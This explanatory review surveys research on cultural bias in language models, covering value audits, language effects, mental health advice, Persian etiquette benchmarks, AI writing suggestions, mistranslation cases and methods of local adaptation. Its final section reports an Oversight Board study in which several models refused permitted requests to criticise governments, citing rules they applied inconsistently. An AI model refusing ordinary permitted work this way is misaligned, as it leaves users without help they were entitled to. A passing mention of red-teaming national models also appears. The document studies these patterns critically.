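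Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents struggle at home. The prompts covered ten countries, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other LLMs scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the average was about 4. One of these LLMs also scored how strongly each answer stressed personal autonomy (about 4.6 on average) and family (2.8).

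The paper's main result is that the answers were 0.76 points more individualist than the values of people in the user's country, as measured by the World Values Survey. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85), and Japan was the only country for which the answers were less individualist than the survey values (−0.43). These comparisons are unreliable because the scale must have been stretched. Several national averages are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which would otherwise require everyone surveyed in those countries to give the same extreme answer. Japan's average is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so no answer to those could score as more individualist.

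The audit also uses the wrong survey items. For the eldest-child dilemma, it uses an item that the paper labels "obedience" but that is about whether men make better business executives than women. The survey has a question about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, but the audit didn't use it.

The judges' scores still suggest that the models lean towards individual choice, though the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58) and nobody from the ten countries rated the answers. The lean also depends on the topic. When a user wanted to challenge a manager's decision, all three models tended to advise caution.

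A model's country of origin also didn't predict which side its answer favored in one family dispute. *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules, includes a dilemma that sets a child's preferences against parental authority. Answers from the Chinese models Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek favored the child, as did those from GPT-4o and Llama, while answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 favored the parents. This single example doesn't fit a simple pattern in which American models' answers favor the individual and Chinese models' answers favor the family.

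### When the language of the question changes the answer

The 35-year-old might get different advice if they asked in another language. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang tested this in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tests in English and Chinese, 100 times in each language.

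Some tests measured social orientation, or how far people see themselves as independent individuals or as part of a group. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose among pairs of circles with different amounts of overlap to show how close a person is to family or colleagues. Other tests measured cognitive style, for example by asking the models whether personality or circumstances explained someone's behaviour, and whether two children who fight at kindergarten might one day become lovers.

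Both models gave more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English, choosing circles with more overlap and agreeing more with collectivist statements. They also put more weight on circumstances and expected more change, as Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. When asked to choose an insurance company's slogan, GPT preferred one about "your future" in English and one about "your family's future" in Chinese, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*.

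Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards come from research on people, and they don't transfer well to repeated runs of one model. A standardised effect size divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers. When a model answers the same question a hundred times, its answers may vary far less than those of a hundred people, so even a small shift can count as a large effect.

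Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, repeated several of the tests on eight newer models with more questions and found that the language made little difference overall. A few models changed their answers on particular tasks, but none did so consistently. For instance, the language affected GPT-4.1's answers in two tasks, and ERNIE 4.5 was the only model whose choice of circles depended on it.

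This wasn't an exact replication. Lu and his co-authors hadn't released their test questions, so Sun and Wang wrote their own, and they also required the models to give reasons. In one test they told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and his co-authors had already found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so the test was likely to miss a difference between languages. *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the critique, saying it didn't fundamentally challenge the original conclusions. The original effect probably exists in the two older models, but an operator can't assume that a current model shows it.

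If the language of a question does set the values in the answer, two siblings could get different advice because one writes in Chinese and the other in English. Neither would know, since each sees only one answer. Language is also weak evidence of what a person values. A woman in Shanghai might choose English because she wants to think about her problem in terms other than her family's, or just because her work computer is set to English.

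The direction of the shift isn't consistent across models either. When users in Jeripity Venkata's audit stated their country, Claude's answers were 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's were 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. These comparisons hold the country constant, so the faulty survey benchmarks don't affect them.

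Naming a culture in an English prompt doesn't produce the same advice as writing in that culture's language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models 600 questions from an English-language forum on everyday interpersonal problems. For each of 12 other languages, the models either answered a translated question in that language or answered the English question as a "native speaker". The researchers translated the foreign-language answers into English and compared the two sets.

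One question came from someone whose boyfriend answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When told to answer in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. Across the whole study, the "native speaker" answers used more warm and friendly words but paid less attention to the other person's feelings. When the models had to pick a course of action, the native-speaker instruction made them choose confrontation more often and indirect approaches, such as mediation or compromise, less often. Won and Hu say they don't know which version real Korean speakers would find more fitting.

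### Mental health support

Many people in distress now turn to chatbots for advice. Zewail and colleagues warn that a therapy chatbot might put personal boundaries above family loyalty. That remains a hypothesis, but there is some evidence that language affects how readily a model recommends professional help.

Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who couldn't concentrate and had no energy. The models had to respond as a bilingual person who grew up in China or the United States, and rate from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist.

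| | Message in English | Message in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o: friend's depression | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o: would recommend a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3: friend's depression | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3: would recommend a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 |

All four differences are statistically significant, even the 1.5-point gap in ChatGPT's depression ratings, which would hardly matter to anyone. DeepSeek rated the friend's depression at exactly 40 every time in Chinese, and its English ratings barely varied, so the 23-point gap amounts to about nine standard deviations. Psychologists almost never see an effect that large in people. The gap in points is a better guide to what a user would notice, and by that measure the most important result is that DeepSeek was reluctant to recommend a therapist when responding in Chinese.

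It's less clear which answer is better. Earlier research found that Chinese–English bilinguals also view seeking help more favourably when they read about it in English, so the models may be reproducing a real human pattern. But if the friend is seriously depressed, an answer that imitates local stigma would serve them badly, even if it fits the culture. The experiment used one short message and asked the models to imitate people, so it doesn't show what either model would tell a user who simply asked for help.

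Direct translation can also make a diagnosis sound like a different one. *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions* examined mental health support in Arabic from ChatGPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. It tended to give the same advice whatever the patient's culture, and it translated "mental" in "mental disorders" with a word that strictly refers to psychosis. Errors serious enough to break down communication made up no more than 5 per cent of all errors, but this figure doesn't measure how many patients were affected. Telling even one anxious person that they have a psychotic illness could do real damage.

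Models may misjudge Western users too. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models with people from the United States, Mexico and Chile, and found that the models misrepresented even European Americans, whose emotional norms psychologists have documented well. The paper suggests that a support chatbot that expresses too much closeness could seem intrusive to people who expect more reserve. Like the warning about family loyalty, this is a conjecture about patients based on a test of models.

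Research on human therapists gives some reason to expect that a better cultural fit would help. Psychological treatments adapted for refugees and migrants work slightly better than unadapted ones, and fewer people drop out, according to research summarised in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*. Developers have started to build such adaptations into chatbots. The chatbot described in *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness* was designed for Chinese students. It expresses emotions indirectly, appeals to family harmony, and addresses the fear that asking for help means losing face. Experts rated its cultural relevance at 4.1 out of 5. Showing that the adaptation itself helps would require comparing the chatbot with an unadapted version.

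In *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026), licensed psychologists and LLMs respond in Bangla to real counselling cases from Bangladesh, and expert psychologists check the evaluations of their replies. This design is useful because a psychologist who works in Bangla can recognise advice that local families would not accept, which an LLM judge might miss.

Good advice may also depend on who gives it. George Mikros, of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, argues that human counsellors answer to a tradition, a community and the person they advised, while a chatbot offers "authority without accountability". An aunt who recommends leaving a marriage, for example, will still have to face the family afterwards. Some users may prefer a chatbot because it has no such ties, particularly if their problem is with their family.

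### Taarof and everyday manners

People also need help with manners they didn't grow up with. Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean literally what they say. An Iranian taxi driver may tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time," but the passenger should insist on paying. Someone offered tea is expected to decline at first, and the host then offers again, so "no, thank you" can be a polite step towards accepting.

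*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduced TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios on topics such as gifts, payments and compliments, all checked by native speakers. Persian etiquette calls for taarof in 70 per cent of the scenarios. In the rest it would be out of place, for example when an employee offers the boss a traditional drink and a refusal could seem disrespectful. Five LLMs played one of the characters, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 replies. Three groups of 11 people also answered 30 of the scenarios.

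| | Correct when taarof is appropriate (%) | Correct when it is out of place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five LLMs | 34–42 | 76–93 |

In English, the models did about as well as foreigners. Their replies were usually polite by general standards. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations. A typical mistake was to accept an offer with warm thanks. An operator who tests a chatbot with a general politeness score would miss most of these errors.

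Every model improved when the scenarios were in Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The models could evidently handle taarof better than their English answers showed. Using the local language worked better here than in the tests of moral values, perhaps because Persian text contains many real exchanges of taarof to imitate.

Training also helped. With 12 worked examples in the prompt, the small Llama 3 model improved from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent on the scenarios that call for taarof. Fine-tuning it on good replies brought it to 59.0 per cent, and training it to prefer good replies over bad ones brought it to 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' score. Its score on the other scenarios rose too, from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. But GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results,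 so the model may partly have learned to produce replies that GPT-4 rates highly.

Some correct answers were given for the wrong reasons. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined on the grounds that men and women sharing food wasn't appropriate in Iran. Refusing was the expected response, but not because of gender. Someone who relied on such an answer would behave correctly but come away with a false belief about Iranians.

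TaarofBench tests whether a model can take part in taarof, while a traveller mostly needs the custom explained. A model that plays a passenger badly might still explain the driver's offer well if the traveller asked about taarof by name. But a traveller who has never heard of taarof will probably ask something like "My driver says the ride is free, how do I thank him?", and a helpful answer would have to correct the assumption that the ride is free. All five models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do this better.

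*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises TaarofBench for covering only one narrow type of interaction. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of everyday norms across ten East and Southeast Asian regions and 58 subgroups within them. An LLM plays a user who needs practical help and reveals the relevant details over several turns. The assistant must infer the cultural constraints from the conversation, and a judging model assesses it against a hidden list of taboos and success criteria. In one case, a young woman in Singapore has to hold mourning rites for her mother in a small flat and fit them around night shifts.

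GPT-5 mini gave the best help of the 18 models tested. Tan and colleagues found that their automated scores agreed well with human ratings, but one of their examples shows that the automated judge can be lenient. In it, a Malaysian Chinese father is negotiating with a hotel about a wedding tea ceremony, and one criterion for failure is overlooking the conflict between the ritual and the hotel's safety rules. The judge gave the assistant 5 for helpfulness even though the father had to point out that it forgot about fire safety for the incense. The test also draws its norms from Wikipedia and a list of 962 taboos, so it may reward textbook versions of a culture that many families don't follow.

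### Writing with AI suggestions

A writing assistant can affect how people express themselves even when they don't ask it about culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. The first three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the last was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants in each country saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with the tab key.

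To measure how similar the texts were, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning and style. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of Indian and American texts on the same topic. This measure treats each list as an arrow and scores how close two arrows are in direction, with 1 meaning identical.

The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, so part of the increase came from everyone moving towards GPT-4o's style. To find out which group moved more, the researchers compared each country's texts written with AI to the other country's texts written without it. Suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards the Americans' unaided style more than they moved the Americans' writing towards the Indians',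 though both effects were small.

A second test also points to convergence. A simple classifier correctly identified whether a text's author was Indian or American 90.6 per cent of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5 per cent when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Emails about leave mention few dishes or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because suggestions didn't significantly reduce the Indian participants' grammatical errors.

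The clearest examples concern festivals, where AI suggestions had more effect on how people described their festival than on which one they chose. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any holiday. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and always pizza or sushi for a food. Most Indians ignored these suggestions. Three of the 24 who wrote without AI chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 who wrote with it, which is about the same share.

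With AI, the average time per text fell by 35 per cent for Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and by 30 per cent for Americans, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between the two reductions wasn't statistically significant. The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans benefited more, because they gained more per suggestion. This measure is a person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. But it counts words the person typed unaided as part of the gain from suggestions, and it automatically gives a lower score to anyone who accepts more of them, as the Indians did. The evidence for convergence is therefore stronger than the evidence for unequal speed gains, which is weak.

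Whether convergence harms the writer depends on the text. Someone applying for a job at an American company may want an email that doesn't stand out, but a person writing to an older relative, or recording how their family celebrates Diwali, loses something if the phrases come from another culture. The participants were mostly graduates who worked on an English-language platform and wrote for strangers, so the experiment can't show how people would use suggestions in letters that matter to them.

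### Mistranslation in policing and asylum cases

The best-documented harm to individuals in cross-cultural communication comes from translation. In October 2017, the newspaper *Haaretz* reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. The post showed him next to a bulldozer with the caption "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's automatic translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours.

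In 2023, the news site *Rest of World* reported a case of more lasting harm. A US court had denied asylum to a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan because her written statement didn't match her interviews. She had told interviewers she went through an event alone, but the statement seemed to mention other people. A human translator who checked the documents found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

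Like the Virginia vaccine page, both cases involved older translation tools and officials who didn't have the output checked. Even a correct translation can mislead an official who doesn't know the speaker's norms of politeness. If an Iranian applicant declines an offer to postpone an interview in order to be polite, an accurate translation will include the refusal but not the reason for it.

AI can also help people who disagree to understand each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) had pairs of Americans with opposing views on gun control chat while an LLM suggested more considerate wording to one person in each pair. The other person rated the conversation more highly, but neither side's opinion on guns changed. Political opponents in one country share a language and most of their manners, so the same help might be less reliable between cultures.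 In *AI as Relational Translator*, Xiao and Calvo (2026) propose systems that would help people from different cultures understand each other, rather than chatbots that keep them company.

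## Adapting a system to local norms: methods and limits

When a system's defaults don't suit its users, the operator can name a country in the prompt, add examples, train the model on regional text, switch to a model built in the region, send hard cases to local reviewers, or design the system with the people who will use it. Researchers have tested country prompts far more often than local review or community design, probably because prompts are very easy to try.

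### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting leaves the model unchanged, so it can work only if the model already knows something about the country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested it on five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They asked each model ten survey questions, on topics such as happiness and respect for authority, and used the answers to place it on a map of the values of 107 countries and territories. They then told the model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country, asked the questions again, and measured how far its new position was from that of the country's people.

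Naming the country in the prompt moved GPT-4o closer to the local position for 71 per cent of the countries and territories, GPT-4 for 78 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo for 81 per cent. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, which is still about as far as its default position was from Uruguay's. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan and from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, which the default had matched almost perfectly. An operator who adds a country to every prompt as a precaution can therefore make the answers worse for people the default already suited.

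The share of countries for which a model improves is a poor guide to how much it improves. GPT-3 moved closer to 80 per cent of countries, a larger share than GPT-4o, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five openly available models. They also had software write the instruction. A second model proposed wordings, and the software tested them on four fifths of the countries and kept the one with the lowest average distance. The last column of the table shows how the best version of this method did on the remaining countries.

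| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Distance, instruction written by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Simply naming the country helped every model on average, and the software improved on that for four of the five. When a much smaller model proposed the wordings, the results were mostly no better than with the plain prompt. The software also tuned its instruction on the same ten questions used for the final score. The results therefore show that an instruction can carry over to new countries, but not that it would carry over to new questions, let alone to leaflets or advice.

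Other follow-ups found less consistent gains. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), naming the country reduced the total distance across six countries for seven of eight models, but the models did worse than expected for France. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that cultural prompts brought models 18.7 per cent closer to American and Chinese values in English, but only 4.9 per cent closer in Simplified Chinese, the language most users in China would write in. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, giving a model the same nationality as the survey respondents raised its similarity to them by only about 0.04 on questions from the World Values Survey, while the models were about 0.30 more similar to Americans than to Chinese people.

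Even a large gain on a survey may not carry over to other tasks. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) gave models personas from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan and examined how they appraised emotional situations. Their appraisals were statistically indistinguishable from those they gave without a persona. A chatbot that knows its user is Nigerian might therefore answer a questionnaire more like a Nigerian would and still interpret a family quarrel the same way as before. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in longer tasks. In the CREHate tests on hate speech, GPT-4 agreed slightly less with Singaporeans when it was asked to judge posts as they would.

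### Examples and steering

Worked examples, which a model can imitate, improved a small Llama model's handling of taarof and lowered most of the bias scores in Africa Health Check. But someone who knows the culture has to choose the examples, and the examples may not help with other topics. A model shown a few exchanges about taxi fares and compliments could still give poor advice about an Iranian funeral.

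Developers with access to a model's internal calculations can also try activation steering, which adjusts those calculations while the model produces an answer. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering can shift a model's cultural values without retraining it, but that shifting one dimension of values consistently shifted another too. For example, an operator who wanted advice to give more weight to family might also get more deference to authority. The tests used dilemmas with two possible answers, so it's unclear how steering affects ordinary conversation.

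### Training on regional news

Training on regional text changes the model itself. At Spotify, Chan and colleagues adapted BERT, an early language model, into ten versions of a podcast moderation model, each for one country or territory, such as India, Kenya or the UK. They first trained each version to summarise up to 50,000 popular news articles from its region, assuming that local news reflects local culture. They then trained it to write explanations like those moderators had given for their decisions, and finally to sort podcast excerpts into violations and acceptable content.

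Only the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia had enough labelled violations for a test. Each version's score is the probability that it ranks a random violation above a random acceptable excerpt, so guessing would score 0.5. The American version did best on American content (0.948) and the British version on British content (0.880), both by statistically significant margins. On Australian content, the British version (0.925) and the Australian one (0.918) scored about the same. On Canadian content, the American version (0.891) scored higher than the Canadian one (0.839), perhaps because the American data contained more violations to learn from.

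Training on local news worked clearly better than training on other regions' news in two of the four countries. Some of the improvement probably had little to do with culture, because every version beat plain BERT, whichever region's news it had learned from. The researchers suggest that BERT's original training text was out of date. All four test countries are Western, so the results don't show whether the method would reduce errors in Nigeria or Malaysia.

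Ten local raters ranked explanations written by four of the versions. Raters in the UK, the United States and Canada most often put their own country's version first, but each country had only two or three raters, so this result could have been due to chance.

One of the paper's examples, an excerpt from an Australian podcast, raises a doubt about what the local versions learned. The podcast discussed the Voice, a proposal to give Indigenous Australians representation under the constitution. Local moderators had judged the excerpt acceptable but worth watching. The American version estimated a 13 per cent probability that it broke the rules, and the Australian version estimated 45 per cent. Chan and colleagues present the higher estimate as a better grasp of the context, but it also brought the model closer to wrongly removing a political opinion. The Australian version's explanation also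 cited a phrase, "race deal", that doesn't occur in the excerpt.

### Models built in the country

Some governments and companies build a national model. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in six languages, with between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per language. Many of the questions came from citizenship tests and school or civil service exams. China's Qwen2-72B scored highest on the Chinese questions, with 85.3 per cent compared with GPT-4o's 81.7. In the other languages, the national models scored lower than GPT-4o. The Korean model HyperClovaX answered 71.7 per cent of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 87.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Thailand's Typhoon scored 27 points lower than GPT-4o in Thai, and a Nordic model built in Sweden did much worse than GPT-4o in Norwegian.

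Typhoon and the Nordic model have only 8 billion parameters and are adapted versions of Meta's Llama 3, so their low scores may reflect their size more than their origin. But a small country with a small budget will often have to choose between a small local model like these and a larger foreign one. Chae and colleagues also tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, and concluded that developers of national models often neglect basic safety.

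A citizenship test measures knowledge, and a model can know a country's holidays without reflecting its people's values. The evidence on values is mixed. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that Chinese models answer surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes that American and Chinese models each reflect the values of the country that built them, and that changing the prompt language makes little difference. That study inferred values from the models' responses to debate statements, using automatically generated labels. The earlier study put the same questions to models and to thousands of people, so its comparison is more direct, though debate statements may be closer to what users discuss.

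Local models may have a clearer advantage in their home language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared asking about a culture in its own language with translating the question into English. For most languages, English worked as well or better. However, models built in China, the United Arab Emirates and France gained more, or lost less, than other models when questions were asked in Chinese, Arabic and French respectively instead of English. They did not necessarily perform better overall.

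An operator who can't afford to build a model can still choose among existing ones by language. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score when models answered in local languages, but another model did better in 36 of the 91 languages.

### Local reviewers and community design

Sending hard cases to local reviewers changes who makes the decision without changing the model. Spotify's local moderators could flag content as "FYI" if it broke no global rule but seemed risky in their country. The flag alerted the people who write the rules, so local knowledge could change policy as well as improve the decision on one podcast. Chan and colleagues checked how their models scored these cases, but they didn't measure whether the flags improved any decisions.

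A platform could also use disagreement between regional models to pick cases for review. The excerpt about the Voice would be an obvious candidate. But reviewers see only what the system sends them, and a fond greeting that a classifier labels a slur with 98 per cent confidence won't count as a hard case. Local review also fails when companies give moderators posts in dialects they don't speak, as the Center for Democracy & Technology found.

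Community design involves local people before anyone writes a prompt or collects training data. They can point out that grandparents make the decision or that the clinic closes at noon, which training on national news would not reveal. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* describes participatory work in Latin America and links the need for such work to the shortage of regional data. It cites a review of more than 1,800 datasets, the vast majority of which came from Europe and North America.

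The best trial evidence so far is indirect. Somali American teenagers preferred health ads that members of their community had helped to make, but the comparison ads differed in other ways too. A panel can also be unrepresentative. For example, five volunteers who are free in the afternoon may share the intended users' language but not their income, age or religion. An operator who consults a panel only about colours and clothing will adapt the system only superficially.

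### The argument for following the user's culture

All these methods assume that a system ought to adapt. The argument for adapting is that societies differ in their values, and a system needs a default, which will favour some of those values over others. A company shouldn't impose one society's values on people who don't share them, so the system should follow the user's culture.

Surveys support the premise that values differ, although individuals often differ much more than countries do, as they did in the ratings of offensive comments. The premise about defaults is also sound, but "impose" is too strong a word for advice that a user can ignore or a suggested phrase that a user can delete. It fits content moderation better, because a person whose post is removed can't ignore the removal.

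The last step of this argument is the weakest, because a person's culture is only a way of guessing their values. If imposing values is wrong because the person doesn't share them, the system should respect that person's own values. A chatbot that presses the majority view in India on an Indian woman who rejects it is still imposing values she doesn't share.

### Variety within a country and stereotypes

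One objection to adapting a system to a country's norms is that a country is not one culture. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that the average Chinese answers to the MFQ-2, a questionnaire about moral values, were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. Language is no better as a guide, since *INCLUDE-2.0* found that asking about a region in the local language can help more in some countries than in others that share the language.

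A local default can still be an improvement. Suppose that 70 out of 100 users in a country see an ageing parent's care as a family decision and 30 see it as their own. A local default would suit 70 users, compared with 30 for an individualist one. If the chatbot instead asks who else has a say, its advice could suit nearly all 100. Asking takes time, and some users will give up or not know how to answer, so it makes most sense when the answer would change the advice, which is unlikely if the user only wants to know the dose of a painkiller.

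Naming a nationality can also make a model rely on stereotypes. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) tested four models with 110 national personas and asked which emotion a person would feel in situations such as a big fight with their parents. The answers differed significantly by nationality, but they exaggerated cultural norms and often didn't match what people from those countries reported, especially for negative emotions such as anger. This seems to conflict with the finding that personas left appraisals of emotions unchanged, but the studies used different tasks, and a persona may change which emotion a model names without changing how it analyses the situation.

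Leaving out a person's nationality reduces stereotyping but doesn't eliminate it. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced stated nationalities with typical names from those countries, and models still made stereotyped errors, though fewer. A chatbot that never asks where users come from could still treat a user named Fatima differently from one named Emily.

Describing the readers' situation is better than naming their nationality. For the measles post, "The grandmother has a say, and a nurse gives the injections at the clinic" gives a model the information it needs and leaves less room for stereotypes than "write for parents in this country". An operator who has to write such a description will also notice sooner what they don't know about the readers.

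### Minorities, medical facts and rights

A system that follows majority norms can harm people whom the majority treats badly. In the World Values Survey, 91 per cent of respondents in New Zealand said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with only 23 per cent in Tajikistan, where most chose an intermediate answer. A chatbot that matched Tajik opinion would score well on the usual measures of adaptation, but it would be dangerous to a woman asking whether she should put up with her husband's violence.

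*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested whether less Western models give answers that violate human rights more often. Five older models answered a survey, and three LLMs judged the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. The judges found violations of the Universal Declaration in 15.6 per cent of answers from BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, and 11.9 per cent of answers from GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that wider cultural representation brings a higher risk of discriminatory answers.

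Their own results support this only weakly. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five, had a rate of 13.9 per cent, almost the same as the Chinese model Qwen (14.0), and it had the highest rate of all under the Southeast Asian charter. GPT-4's good results may therefore reflect better training rather than Western values. The judges also counted some factual claims as violations, such as the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running, which describes an abuse without approving of it.

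The objection doesn't depend on those results, because the survey shows that majorities sometimes approve of serious harm. One reply is to offer several views. A chatbot could tell the woman in Tajikistan how her relatives might react, what the law says and where she can get help, without presenting the majority's opinion as the answer. Zhou and colleagues also suggest Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. These could include human rights, though the researchers expect this to solve only part of the problem.

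Medical facts don't vary with the audience either. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 rated the same symptoms of depression as milder in Chinese than in English. Bilingual people show a similar pattern, so the lower rating might pass a test of cultural fit. A system can avoid underrating symptoms by adapting its explanation and advice to the audience while keeping the medical facts fixed. For someone who fears the stigma of mental illness, it might describe depression as exhaustion and suggest a family doctor before a therapist.

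Basic rights are harder to hold fixed than facts, because people disagree about which issues involve them. Two researchers checked a sample of answers for Zhou and colleagues and agreed on 88 per cent of them. They disagreed, for example, about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. Many cases are still clear, including domestic violence.

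### Ten models and criticism of governments

A system can also defer to local norms that its user has no reason to follow. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested this with ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the United States).

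In March 2026 the researchers sent each model seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each place, and repeated every request five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable response. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia. Two kinds asked for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical poem. The others asked for opinions, or for material that justified violence or joked about it. A classifier sorted the responses into refusals and completed requests, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97 per cent of a test sample.

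On average, the models refused 14 per cent of the requests for criticism about the permissive places and 34 per cent about the restrictive ones, but rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places (%) | Refused, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
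| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |

Some refusals cited rules that the models didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, once saying that it couldn't write one about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers requested against each of Donald Trump and King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro often cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, which don't bind a user in Australia.

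The models refused opinion questions at the same rate for both groups of places, 41 per cent, and refused nearly all requests involving violence. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, and more likely to say that people shouldn't protest against the restrictive ones. In 57 per cent of the answers against protesting, the model's reasoning mentioned risk. Concern for protesters' safety could explain part of the pattern, but the models also refused to help people who were in no danger.

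The Oversight Board states that it "cannot determine the cause" of the link between national laws and refusals. It lists several possible causes, including biases in the training data, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, and combinations of these. The results make a single explanation unlikely. A company-wide policy of obeying foreign laws is unlikely at Google, because its Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent of the requests about restrictive places while its Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, mostly because of two Anthropic models. Those models may have learned to avoid topics connected with China, regardless of local law.

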